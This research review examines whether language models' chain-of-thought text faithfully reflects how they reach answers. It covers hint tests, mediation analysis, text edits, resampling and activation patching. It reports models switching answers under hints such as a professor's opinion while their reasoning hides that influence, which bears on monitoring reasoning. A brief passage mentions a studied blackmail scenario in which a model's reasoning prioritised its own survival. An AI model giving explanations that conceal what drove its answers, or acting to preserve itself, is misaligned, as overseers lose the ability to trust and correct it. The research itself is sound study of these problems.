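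Barez and colleagues trace these failures to how transformers compute. Many parts of a network work on a problem at once, while a text presents steps one at a time. A model that needs the square root of 144 might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run something like a root-finding procedure and match the problem to similar ones from training, all at the same time. A written derivation describes at most one of these routes, and deleting the derivation may leave the answer unchanged because the other routes still produce it. They acknowledge that most of the evidence about such mechanisms comes from smaller models, but they expect the mismatch to persist because larger models share the same basic design.

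Better training has helped models mention hints in their explanations, but they still often leave them out. In work by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same training in reasoning. R1 still failed to mention the hint in the other 41% of cases.

Barez and colleagues worry that people act on these explanations. If a car's vision system takes a cyclist for a static sign and the text reports no obstacles ahead, engineers may debug the wrong fault. To see how much research relies on reasoning text, they had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's computation. The figure was 14 of 35 for medical papers and 14 of 37 for papers on autonomous systems. These shares are rough because GPT-4o read only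 excerpts and the groups are small.

Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning text can help people monitor a model, and that on hard tasks it may be part of the computation. They also accept that an explanation may leave out minor factors. But they ask researchers who present the text as an explanation to also report tests of its faithfulness.

An example from Barez and colleagues shows why it helps to separate the two routes. A prompt about a triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm falsely states that these add up to 32 cm. The model copies the 32 into the last step of its derivation and gives it as the answer. Barez and colleagues present this as a case where the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. But the answer may well depend on the written 32, and changing it to 30 might change the answer to 30. The text could carry the whole effect of the false statement without showing where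 the number came from, which would be an omission rather than a lack of dependence.

### What Zaman and Srivastava found

Zaman and Srivastava looked for effects of this kind in texts that never mention a hint. They tested three small instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They then repeated part of the work with Llama-3.3-70B and with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model.

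Their professor hint stated a Stanford professor's opinion. The metadata hint supplied the answer in a tag that looked like part of the question's data. The black-squares hint used black squares to mark the correct options in a few worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. On ARC-Easy, a set of 2,376 school science questions, the metadata hint switched Gemma's answer 2,282 times and the black-squares hint only 69 times.

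By the usual hint test, roughly 80% or more of the small models' switched answers came with unfaithful texts, and the share was nearly 100% with the metadata and black-squares hints. The larger models' rates were sometimes lower, falling to as low as 65%. But many of the texts that failed this test, including more than half in some models, passed one of two other tests, which replace the text with filler or make the model unlearn one of its steps.

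One pair of texts shows what a hint can do. The question is whether a coin could travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, one model wrote that the mercury's high viscosity would make the coin sink or stick, and answered no. With a professor favoring yes, it wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity, so the flowing metal would carry the coin along. It didn't mention the professor. (Most coins do float on mercury, because mercury is denser than they are, so this hint happened to be right.)

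#### Sampling more texts

Zaman and Srivastava suspected that models often leave out a hint because a short text cannot include everything. If so, a model that omits the hint in one text should mention it in another. They sampled 128 texts per question and adapted a measure from research on code generation, which they call faithful@k. It estimates the chance that at least one of k texts mentions the hint, among texts that lead to the hinted answer. If n texts lead to that answer and m of them mention the hint, then

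faithful@k = 1 − choose(n − m, k) / choose(n, k)

averaged over questions, where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k texts out of n.

Under the professor hint, faithful@16 reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma but stayed below 0.5 for the two small Llama models. Under the other two hints, extra samples made little difference for the small models. Qwen3-32B improved steadily under all three hints.

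Faithful@16 can be high even when few texts mention the hint. If 100 texts lead to the hinted answer and only 10 mention the hint, faithful@16 is 0.84, although someone who reads a single text has a 90% chance of seeing no mention of the hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that chance disclosure would produce similar growth under every hint, so the flat curves are evidence against chance disclosure. But a curve also stays flat if the model almost never mentions the hint, so chance disclosure at different rates for different hints could produce the same pattern. The results show that some models can disclose a professor's influence, but they don't establish why the models usually fail to do so.

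The judge that decided whether each text credited the hint, GPT-OSS-20B, is also a problem. Zaman and Srivastava compared its labels with their own on 100 texts. The labels agreed on 80%, but the judge had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. These figures imply that the human labels included 16 acknowledgments, of which the judge detected 5, and that it wrongly flagged 9 other texts. Labeling every text as having no acknowledgment would have matched the human labels on 84%.

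Missed acknowledgments make models look less open than they are, while false reports make them look more open, and the effect of false reports grows with k. At a rate of 9 in 84 texts, false reports alone could lift faithful@16 above 0.8. The flat curves suggest that they are much rarer under the metadata and black-squares hints, so how much they distort the professor results is uncertain. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler and unlearning tests on texts that contained no hint words, and the overall pattern held.

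#### Measuring the two effects

The mediation analysis depends less on the judge. It covers only texts without hint-related words, so the researchers excluded Qwen3-32B on one set of questions under the professor hint, where it wrote no such texts. They applied the formulas above for the natural direct and indirect effects to the probability of the hinted option. These formulas use only three of the four combinations of prompt and text, so they don't measure the interaction.

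Under the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every set of questions. That is, moving a text written under the hint into a prompt without the hint made the hinted answer more likely, even though the text did not mention the professor. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two of the three sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two.

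The direct effect was generally larger under the metadata hint, and the indirect effect was generally larger under the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a tag containing the answer lets the model skip working it out, so its text becomes a justification, whereas a subtler cue acts by steering the reasoning. This is plausible, but the hints also differ in other ways. The black squares also switched few answers, and those may have been close decisions that a text could easily change.

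The texts also affected answers by making other options less likely. In one example, a model had to infer what a desert with fossilized wood used to be. Without a hint, it considered forest, glacier and grassland before wrongly choosing desert. When the hint was that a professor favored forest, it chose forest without mentioning glacier or grassland.

For Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative on both sets of questions. The texts it wrote under the hint made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was removed. A negative indirect effect can accompany a positive total effect. In Pearl's example, a birth-control pill is suspected of causing blood clots, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots. In Qwen's case, the reasoning may have supported the original answer while the hint made the hinted answer more likely, and the text would then be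 a poor guide to the model's final answer. Zaman and Srivastava say only that the text may play a suppressive role.

They also translated the models' intermediate hidden states into words. Terms related to the hint ranked highly even where the text never used them, often near the word "answer" or at the start of a numbered step. So information about the hint was present while the models wrote. This alone does not show that the information affected the answer, and the indirect effects are stronger evidence that it did.

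Barez and colleagues reply briefly that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, but that any notable amount of it is dangerous. Both sides accept that a text can leave out minor factors, but a hint that changed the answer was not minor. The mediation results are good evidence against the claim that such texts have no influence, but not against the claim that they omit major factors.

### An earlier measurement with changed questions

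Paul, West and colleagues (2024) had already used direct and indirect effects to study reasoning text in *Making Reasoning Matter*, but they changed the question instead of adding a hint. For example, GPT-4 turned "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" into the same question about Neptune. The researchers discarded poor rewrites by hand, then obtained reasoning for both versions of each question.

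For the direct effect, they paired the new question with the original reasoning. For the indirect effect, they paired the original question with the new reasoning, so that the model had to answer about Vulcan after reading that Poseidon and Neptune have similar roles. In each case the effect was the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points. ChatGPT and GPT-4 worked with their own reasoning:

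| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that models do not reliably use their reasoning. However, they noticed that GPT-4 often recognized the substituted steps as wrong and wrote correct ones, much as a sensible student would ignore the worked solution to a different problem. GPT-4's low figure on GSM8K therefore does not necessarily mean that it ignores its own reasoning.

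In a second experiment, twelve models received reasoning written by GPT-4. Paul and colleagues call the results "controlled" effects, but they don't use the term in Pearl's sense. He held that an indirect effect has no controlled version, because fixing a variable cannot block the direct path. ChatGPT's indirect effect on StrategyQA was 15.3 points with its own reasoning but only 2.6 with GPT-4's.

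Paul and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may discourage models from using the text, but this pattern does not hold for every model. Llama-2-7B's indirect effect on GSM8K was 27.5 points in the base version and 1.4 in the chat version, and Bao and colleagues saw a similar decline in Mistral-7B. But Stable Vicuna and ChatGPT, which were also trained on human feedback, had indirect effects of 45.1 and 57.8 points on GSM8K, far above their direct effects.

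Using accuracy as the outcome is problematic because it misses changes from one wrong option to another, and a model cannot lose more accuracy than it had. On GSM8K, the indirect effect for Llama-3-70B fell from 66.9 points on two-step problems to 37.5 on six-step problems and zero on seven-step problems. Paul and colleagues take this to mean that longer reasoning is less faithful, but the drop may be partly because the model got fewer of the long problems right to begin with. The measure also conflicts with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that faithfulness should not depend on whether an answer is correct. Zaman and Srivastava avoid these difficulties by tracking the probability of one option.

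### Texts that only announce the answer

Zaman and Srivastava infer from the indirect effects that texts which never mention a hint are not purely post-hoc, but a text can rationalize an earlier decision and also cause the final answer, because the model reads its own text before it answers. For example, the hint might settle the answer in the hidden states before the text begins, and the model might simply write "The answer is B." Moving that sentence into the prompt that lacks the hint would probably raise the probability of B from 0.10 to nearly 1. The indirect effect would be close to 0.90, three times as large as in the worked example, although the sentence doesn't explain how the model arrived at B.

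This could explain part of the effect Zaman and Srivastava measured. The four hinted texts they print as examples all end by stating the hinted answer, and their procedure has no step for removing such statements.

Small models usually follow an announced answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models correct worked solutions to GSM8K problems that ended in a wrong final answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases, compared with 30% for Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and about 1% for Qwen2.5-32B. Most of the models in Zaman and Srivastava's study are in the 3 to 7 billion range. Larger models may be less susceptible, but the correct steps in Garcia's test gave them a reason to reject the announced answer, whereas the steps in a text written under a hint usually support it.

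How much it matters that the text states the answer also depends on the task. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave weaker models growing portions of a stronger model's reasoning and made them answer immediately. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 94.5% of first correct answers came only after the text had stated the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that relies more on knowledge, 64.4% came before the text stated the answer, probably because the weaker models already knew some of the answers. When the models could continue the reasoning before answering, 88% of first correct answers on AIME came before the text stated the answer. So the same text can give a model an answer to copy or reasoning to continue, depending on whether the model can reason further before it answers.

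Hints may also make the answer appear earlier in the text. In one comparison from *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), 48.7% of texts stated the correct answer within their first fifth when the prompt had revealed it, compared with 36.5% when it had not.

Macar and colleagues provide the best evidence that announcements of the answer are not the only part of the text that matters. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each chose a text that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each text off after its first sentence, its second and so on, moved each piece into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. The rate of the hinted answer usually climbed gradually, whereas it would have jumped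 at one sentence if only a final announcement mattered.

The way they chose the texts probably makes the hint's influence look larger than it is. Each text had already led to the hinted answer, and a text chosen the same way from runs without a hint would presumably push toward that answer too. A comparison across all of their texts avoids this problem. In that comparison, the word "Wait", which often signals that a model is reconsidering, appeared 30% less often under a hint.

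A stricter version of the mediation test would delete every statement of the answer before moving the text, and compare the result with the effect of a text that contains only such a statement. An effect that survived the deletion would show that the argument itself influences the model's answer, but not that the argument is a true account of the decision. The mercury text might change the answer of a model that had not seen the professor's opinion, since low viscosity sounds like a reason for a coin to move. But the model had described the viscosity as high when the opinion was absent, and someone who saw only the low-viscosity text could not know this.

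## Tests that edit the reasoning text

Moving a whole reasoning text from one prompt to another can show that the text affects the answer, but not which part of it does. To identify the part, researchers edit the text and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the tests that most later work adapts. They used an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, eight sets of multiple-choice questions and reasoning texts that averaged four sentences. They designed each test to rule out one way in which reasoning could be unfaithful, and did not expect any single test to prove that it is faithful.

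Later researchers added further edits. The question stays the same in all of them.

| Edit | What else stays the same | What researchers measure | What a result can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | The text before the cut | Whether the answer matches the original | That the answer was fixed before the cut |
| Deletion of a sentence | The text before it | Whether the answer changes | That the sentence had no effect |
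| Filler tokens | Sometimes the length | Accuracy, or whether the answer changes | That extra tokens help whatever they contain |
| Inserted mistake | The text before it | Whether the answer changes | That the model ignores the text |
| Contradicted step | The text before it | Whether the conclusion changes | That the step had no effect |
| Text from another question | The style of the reasoning | Accuracy | That any text in this style would help |
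| Paraphrase | The meaning | Accuracy, or whether the answer changes | That the exact wording carries hidden information |

An answer that stays the same after an edit is harder to interpret than one that changes. The model may not have used the text, or it may have detected the edit and corrected it.

### Removing text

In the truncation test, Lanham and colleagues cut each reasoning text after every sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. Their score is roughly the share of these answers that differed from the original answer, averaged over the cuts. It was 0.44 on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but only 0.02 on ARC-Easy, where the model would nearly always have given the same answer without reasoning. The score had little to do with how much reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest score, 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only one percentage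 point.

Lanham and colleagues also deleted the whole reasoning text and compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight question sets, the deletion changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of the one with 175 billion. They conclude that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. A more accurate conclusion may be that larger models need the text less on questions this easy, since a single model also depended on its text less when given easier sums.

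Deleting a single sentence is less straightforward. Suppose a solution reads "12 × 3 = 36" and then "36 + 4 = 40". Deleting the first sentence leaves the 36 in the second, so the model will probably still answer 40. If the researcher also deletes the second sentence and lets the model continue, the model may write the first one again.

Replacing the reasoning with filler tokens tests whether a text helps only by giving the model more rounds of computation. Lanham and colleagues used strings of "..." up to the length of the longest real texts. Accuracy did not improve on any dataset, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit for this model, although other models have gained from filler on some tasks. In their study of hints, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the text with a single "..." and counted the original as faithful if the answer changed. Because this also shortens the text,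 a changed answer could result from losing either the content or the computation.

### Changing what the text says

Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. The mistake had clearly affected the answer through the text. Scores ranged from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on ARC-Easy. They were higher than for truncation on every set, but the order of the sets was almost the same.

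A model's knowledge of the subject affects these scores. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to four small models in eight languages and replaced one word of the reasoning with its opposite. On questions that mainly require knowledge, this shifted the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba, which has far less text to learn from. On mathematics and logic questions, the effect of the mistakes showed no such trend across languages. The researchers argue that a model can ignore a mistake if it remembers the answer, and that in Yoruba it often doesn't remember it. However, only 35% of the Yoruba responses were valid, compared with 97% of the English ones, so the Yoruba figure comes from a more selective group. The result still fits the pattern for model size, and it means that a score describes a model on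 a particular task, not the model in general.

Replacing a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question keeps the style but removes the relevant content. When Paul and colleagues did this to ChatGPT, its accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply, so the right style alone was not enough. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) replaced only one step with the opening of a text on an unrelated topic, then let the model continue. In one case, a model that had been looking for a two-digit number wrote about biased facial recognition for a while, wrote that it had gone off track, and returned to the number.

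### Answering at once or continuing

A researcher who changes one step, for example from "12 × 3 = 36" to "12 × 3 = 35", can do three things with the rest of the text.

Suppose a researcher changes "12 × 3 = 36" to "12 × 3 = 35" in a model's reasoning. If the later sentence "36 + 4 = 40" stays in place, the model will probably answer 40. This measures the direct effect of the edited step with the rest of the text held fixed. If the researcher removes the later sentence and asks for an answer immediately, a model that relies on the text will answer 39. If the researcher lets the model continue reasoning instead, it may write "35 + 4 = 39", or it may write "wait, 12 × 3 is 36" and arrive at 40. Letting the model continue measures the total effect of the step, including any correction the model makes.

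Reasoning models often recover from edits to their reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues made seven kinds of edit at five points in the reasoning texts of nine such models, and sampled eight continuations after each edit. Most models still got most continuations right on nearly all problems, though every model had already solved these problems before the edits. Sentences expressing doubt, normally about 15% of the total, became more frequent after most edits and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences. When the edit inserted a paragraph of irrelevant Wikipedia text, the models' reasoning was between 53% and 665% longer than the original.

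An unchanged answer in such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores its text. A model that writes "wait, that's not right" must have read the mistake, and its corrected sentences may then help cause the answer. The test also partly measures skill at correcting mistakes. QwQ-32B recovered on at least 97% of problems when it continued an edited text, even one written by a much weaker model. A model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered on about 67%, whichever model had written the text.

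*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) has the same problem. It tests agents, which are language models that work through tasks in steps. The method reverses the logic of the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent, then has the agent produce the remaining steps and a new answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates the similarity of the original and new answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is 1 minus that rating. A case counts as a violation if the answers are very similar despite a strong contradiction.

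| Type of question | Mean faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.329 | 20% |

In one case, the edit made the agent start from the premise that humans are not causing climate change, yet its final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh calls such reasoning "theater", but also notes that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. A well-informed reader would do the same with a false premise. So the original first step was not necessary for the answer, but the later steps may have been.

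The numbers are also uncertain. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but reports an overall violation rate of 76.7% from 30 audited texts. The rates in the table cannot all come from those 30 texts, because a rate of 96% requires at least 23 texts and a rate of 92% requires at least 12 more, for a total of at least 35.

Requiring an answer immediately after the edit prevents the model from correcting the reasoning in writing, but it also makes the model answer from unusual text that breaks off or contradicts the question. The model may also react to the edit in its hidden states without writing anything about it.

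### Controls

An edit that changes the meaning of the reasoning text also changes its tokens, and a model may respond to either. A *paraphrase control* rewords the text without changing its meaning, to measure the response to the tokens alone. If inserting a mistake changes 30% of answers and paraphrasing changes 20%, only about 10 percentage points are due to the content of the mistake. When the model samples its continuation, the researcher also needs to rerun the unedited text, because some answers will change by chance.

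Lanham and colleagues used paraphrases to test whether the wording of a model's reasoning contains hidden information. The model that wrote the paraphrases could not see the question, so it could not add a better answer. Because the last sentences usually state the answer, it reworded only the beginning of each text, and the original model wrote the rest. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that hidden information in the wording did not explain the benefit of reasoning. However, accuracy can stay the same when some answers become correct and others become incorrect.

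Paraphrases do not always leave the reasoning intact. In Resck and colleagues' study, paraphrases changed answers twice as often as the one-word mistakes they introduced, so they treated paraphrasing as another kind of damage. They would therefore count a changed answer after paraphrasing as evidence that the model relies on the text, whereas Lanham and colleagues would count it as a sign of hidden information.

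Even an accurate paraphrase can affect a model's later reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues compared 100 paraphrases with the originals by hand to check that the meaning was the same. But only about 7% of sentences in the paraphrases expressed doubt, compared with 15% in the originals, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models wrote texts that were 22% to 62% shorter, and paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. A phrase like "let me check" can lead the model to find an error, so subtracting the effect of such a paraphrase would remove part of what the original text contributed.

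Another control is for where the text states the answer. Garcia corrupted the last third of correct GSM8K solutions, which lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B by 76 points. After Garcia deleted only the line that stated the answer, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 4 points. On synthetic problems whose solutions don't repeat the answer at the end, corrupting the first third lowered accuracy the most, by 77 points. A researcher who tested only the standard solutions might have concluded that the model does its important reasoning near the end.

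Garcia recommends three checks. Researchers should ask the question without the reasoning text, because if the model does about as well, they can't learn anything about the text from the model's resistance to edits. They should also record where the answer appears and edit every part of the text, not just one.

### Testing the tests

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to know how their model reached its answers, so they could not check whether their scores were right. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to create cases where the true reason is known. For example, they gave one copy of a model the false information that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false information that she is a lawyer. Both should say that she is not a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research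 is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and guessing would do so half the time.

None of the tests beat guessing on every task and model. The filler-token test picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model on fact-checking, but only 28% for another. The inserted-mistake test was right 41% to 60% of the time. The paraphrasing test was the most reliable, but its best result was 61%. Scores based on changes in probability did far better than yes-or-no scores, partly because yes-or-no scores often tied and ties counted as failures.

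These results are a reason to distrust any single score, but the benchmark also has weaknesses. The researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves, and their checks suggest that in one of the four tasks the models often did not adopt the false information.

### Edits with a known right answer

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided some of this uncertainty by choosing tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the reasoning text C. C is a structured object, such as a checklist, and the rule might be to count the items marked true. After any edit to C, the rule gives the answer that a model should reach if it relies on C.

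In one example, a model marked seven of eight checklist items true for a student's chemistry answer and gave it a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one item to false, the model gave a 6. In another, a short program adds 1 to 3 and doubles the result. The model's record of the program's steps correctly lists y = 4, which leads to 8. If the researchers change this to y = 7, a model that relies on the record should answer 14, while one that works directly from the program will still answer 8. The model had to answer immediately after the edited checklist or record, so it could not write a correction first.

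Write r(C) for the answer that the rule gives, and C* and Y* for the edited structure and the model's new answer. The two faithfulness scores are

F(ID) = share of cases where Y = r(C)

F(Strong) = share of cases where Y = r(C) and Y* = r(C*)

The first score measures whether the model agrees with its own structure, which it could do without using it. The second also requires the model to follow the edit. Somov and colleagues tested twelve models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. They also reported how often the new answer followed the edited structure, regardless of what happened before. Averaged over the twelve models, the results in percent are:

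| Task | Structure | Agrees with own structure, F(ID) | Follows edited structure | Does both, F(Strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading chemistry answers) | Checklist | 63.3 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| AVeriTeC (checking claims) | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 69.8 | 54.6 | 45.6 |
| TabFact (checking statements against tables) | Database-style query | 29.2 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | Record of each step | 46.3 | 30.3 | 22.8 |

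The gap between the two scores averages about 18 points on RiceChem, 24 on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval, and 7 on TabFact. Somov and colleagues conclude that the structures influence the models but do not reliably determine their answers.

Part of this gap would appear even in a model that always used its structure. If a model tries to apply the rule both times but makes independent errors 20% of the time, F(ID) will be 80% and F(Strong) only 64%. Comparing the first two columns of scores avoids this problem. Between those columns, scores drop by 15 or 16 points on AVeriTeC and CRUXEval but only 6 on RiceChem, and on TabFact the models followed edited queries more often than their own.

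The best evidence of bypass comes from the largest model, Qwen3-235B, on CRUXEval. Its answers agreed with its own record of the program 74% of the time, but with the edited record only 17%. It could evidently work out the result from the program, which was still in the prompt. For Llama-3.1-70B, agreement fell from 60% to 47%, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

To find out how much of the gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, Somov and colleagues had models pass the structure to an external tool that applied the rule. In most cases, the gap fell below 3 points. They infer that much of the apparent unfaithfulness was difficulty with the calculation. This is plausible for the checklists, but the tool also changes the task, because the model only has to copy the structure and can no longer answer directly from the question. On CRUXEval, the researchers themselves attribute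 the original failures to bypass.

Rejecting an edit may also be reasonable. For example, a grader might sensibly trust a student's answer over a checklist that contradicts it. When the researchers told Qwen3-8B to treat the structure as the most reliable source, F(Strong) rose from 52% to 63% on RiceChem but fell from 31% to 21% on AVeriTeC. Training the model on examples of following the edits raised F(Strong) to 73% on RiceChem but did not help on AVeriTeC.

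Models generally followed edits that damaged a correct structure more often than edits that corrected a wrong one. The comparison is not quite fair, because the corrections applied only to cases the model had got wrong, which were probably harder.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

A step can affect the answer without being indispensable. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted three of Pearl's definitions to separate these ideas, with y as the correct answer:

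- The probability of sufficiency applies to a whole text. Among cases where the model answered wrongly with some other text or none, it is the probability that this text would have led to y.
- The probability of necessity applies to a single step. Among cases where the model answered correctly, it is the probability that replacing the step, and letting the later steps adapt, would have led to a wrong answer.
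- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is the probability that the model answers y with the original text and something else with the altered one.

The last of these is easy to estimate if the original text always leads to the correct answer. Write C′ for the text with the step replaced and the rest written anew. Then

PNS = 1 − P(Y = y | X = x, do(C = C′))

If three of ten altered texts still lead to the correct answer, the PNS is 0.7. In practice, Yu and colleagues had a model score each altered text for coherence as well as correctness, so their estimates reflect both. They also required the new steps to differ in meaning from the old ones, which prevents the model from restoring what they removed.

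The researchers deleted steps with low scores. One version of the method cut the average GSM8K solution from 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Solutions to the much harder AIME competition problems barely shrank, from 12.5 steps to 12.3. Most steps in the GSM8K solutions were apparently unnecessary for a correct answer.

An unnecessary step may still have contributed to the original answer. If a text calculates 36 in two different ways, the model can still answer correctly with either calculation removed, so neither is necessary. The definitions also cover only correct answers, so they cannot be used to identify which step caused a mistake.

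### Resampling from the model itself

Most of these edits insert text that the model did not write and might never have written, so they may violate the positivity assumption. Macar and colleagues instead have the model write its own alternatives. They keep the text before a chosen sentence, sample 100 continuations from that point, and select those whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. They compare the outcomes with those of continuations that keep the original sentence.

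Every replacement is text the model can produce after that question and those earlier sentences, so positivity holds. The earlier text is the same in both groups, so it cannot act as a common cause. Only the random draws differ, much as in a randomized experiment. However, a replacement may differ from the original in other ways besides the property of interest.

Inserted text is also less likely to affect a model's reasoning. In the blackmail scenario, about a quarter of the sentences inserted from outside had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11% of resampled sentences.

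A model may return to a removed idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stays out of the text, and call the number of rounds its *resilience*. Sentences in which a model prioritized its own survival disappeared after about one to four rounds, and texts without them led to almost the same outcomes. Sentences that formed a plan had larger effects. The researchers suggest that the survival statements were mostly rationalizations.

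This measure loses some of the advantage of random sampling because it uses only runs in which the idea never came back, and those runs may have taken a different direction for other reasons. Comparing the next sentence avoids this problem but can miss the effect of an idea that the model soon repeats.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a text of 50 sentences requires 5,000 continuations. In their study of résumé screening, Macar and colleagues reduced the computation by sampling one continuation per sentence across 500 texts for each prompt, then averaging over groups of similar sentences. They found, for example, that sentences calling a candidate overqualified made a rejection more likely. However, each average combines sentences with different wording and context.

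Resampling is also little use for sentences a model would almost never write. A driving model that sees a pedestrian might not write "the crosswalk is empty" once in a million attempts. A researcher would have to insert that sentence by hand to find out how the car would respond to it.

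## Tests that change hidden states or weights

A model may correct an edited text, so some researchers leave the text unchanged and instead change the hidden states that the model computes from it, or the weights that produce those states. Later layers can partly compensate for these changes too.

### Copying hidden states between runs

*Activation patching* replaces hidden states in one run of a model with those from another run and measures the change in the answer. Suppose a model has written "12 × 3 = 36" and now has to add 4. A researcher runs the model on a copy of the text that has 35 instead of 36 and records the hidden state at that number after every layer. The researcher then runs the original text, replaces the hidden state at the 36 after one chosen layer with the one recorded at that layer, and lets the remaining layers run. If the probability of 40 falls and that of 39 rises,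 the model was still using the hidden state at that position and layer. The same method works on image positions in models that answer questions about pictures.

The result depends on which layer is patched because attention moves information between positions. If the position that produces the answer copies information about the 36 at layer 10, patching the 36's position at layer 20 is too late. A patch after the last layer cannot affect an answer produced at a different position, because no attention layers remain to carry the change there.

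Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, demonstrated this in toy models with two layers. Each training sequence had a context, a short rationale and a claim, and one of eight underlying conditions determined the claim. The researchers recorded the hidden states at the rationale's positions in one sequence and copied them into a sequence about a different condition. When they copied the states after the first layer, an ordinarily trained model switched to the claim that matched the copied rationale in 31% of 64 pairs. In the rest it kept the original claim, presumably because it could still get the condition from the context. Three other models were also trained with an objective that rewarded hidden states from which a simple classifier could predict the claim. They switched in 73%, 75% and 89% of pairs. No model switched when the researchers copied the states after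 the second layer.

### The CoT Mediation Index

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, use patching to build a score called the CoT Mediation Index (CMI). They run the model on a question, some reasoning text and a reference answer, then on only the question and the answer. One layer at a time, they copy hidden states from the second run into the positions of the reasoning text in the first, and measure how far the log-probability of the reference answer falls. Because any patch may disturb a model, they also patch an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning text and average the results over several random choices.

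Write D(C) for the drop from patching the reasoning positions and D(R) for the drop from patching random ones. If a patch raises the probability of the answer, the drop counts as zero. Then

CMI = (D(C) − D(R)) / (D(C) + D(R))

or zero if this is negative. Two floors guard against noise. If the two drops add up to less than 0.0001, the index is zero, and the denominator is never allowed below 0.001.

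If patching the reasoning positions lowers the reference answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.30, and patching random positions lowers it from 0.60 to 0.48, the drops in natural logarithms are 0.693 and 0.223, and the index is 0.470 / 0.916 = 0.51. If the patches instead lower the probability only to 0.597 and 0.599, they have almost no effect, but the index is still 0.50. This is because the index compares the two drops with each other and indicates little about their size. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues call 1 minus the index "bypass", but this quantity is not the share of an effect that avoids the text.

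They tested eleven models on the first 20 questions in a file of StrategyQA questions. The results for seven of them, averaged over layers, were:

| Model | Mean CMI | Layers with a positive average |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 20 of 32 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 11 of 28 |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 3 of 32 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 3 of 32 |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 4 of 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 1 of 36 |
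| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | none of 36 |

Phi-4 is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning but has a much lower index. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning explains the difference. That is possible, but the models also differ in other ways, and averaging over layers can hide a strong local effect. An index of 0.26 in a single layer would be enough to produce Phi-4's average.

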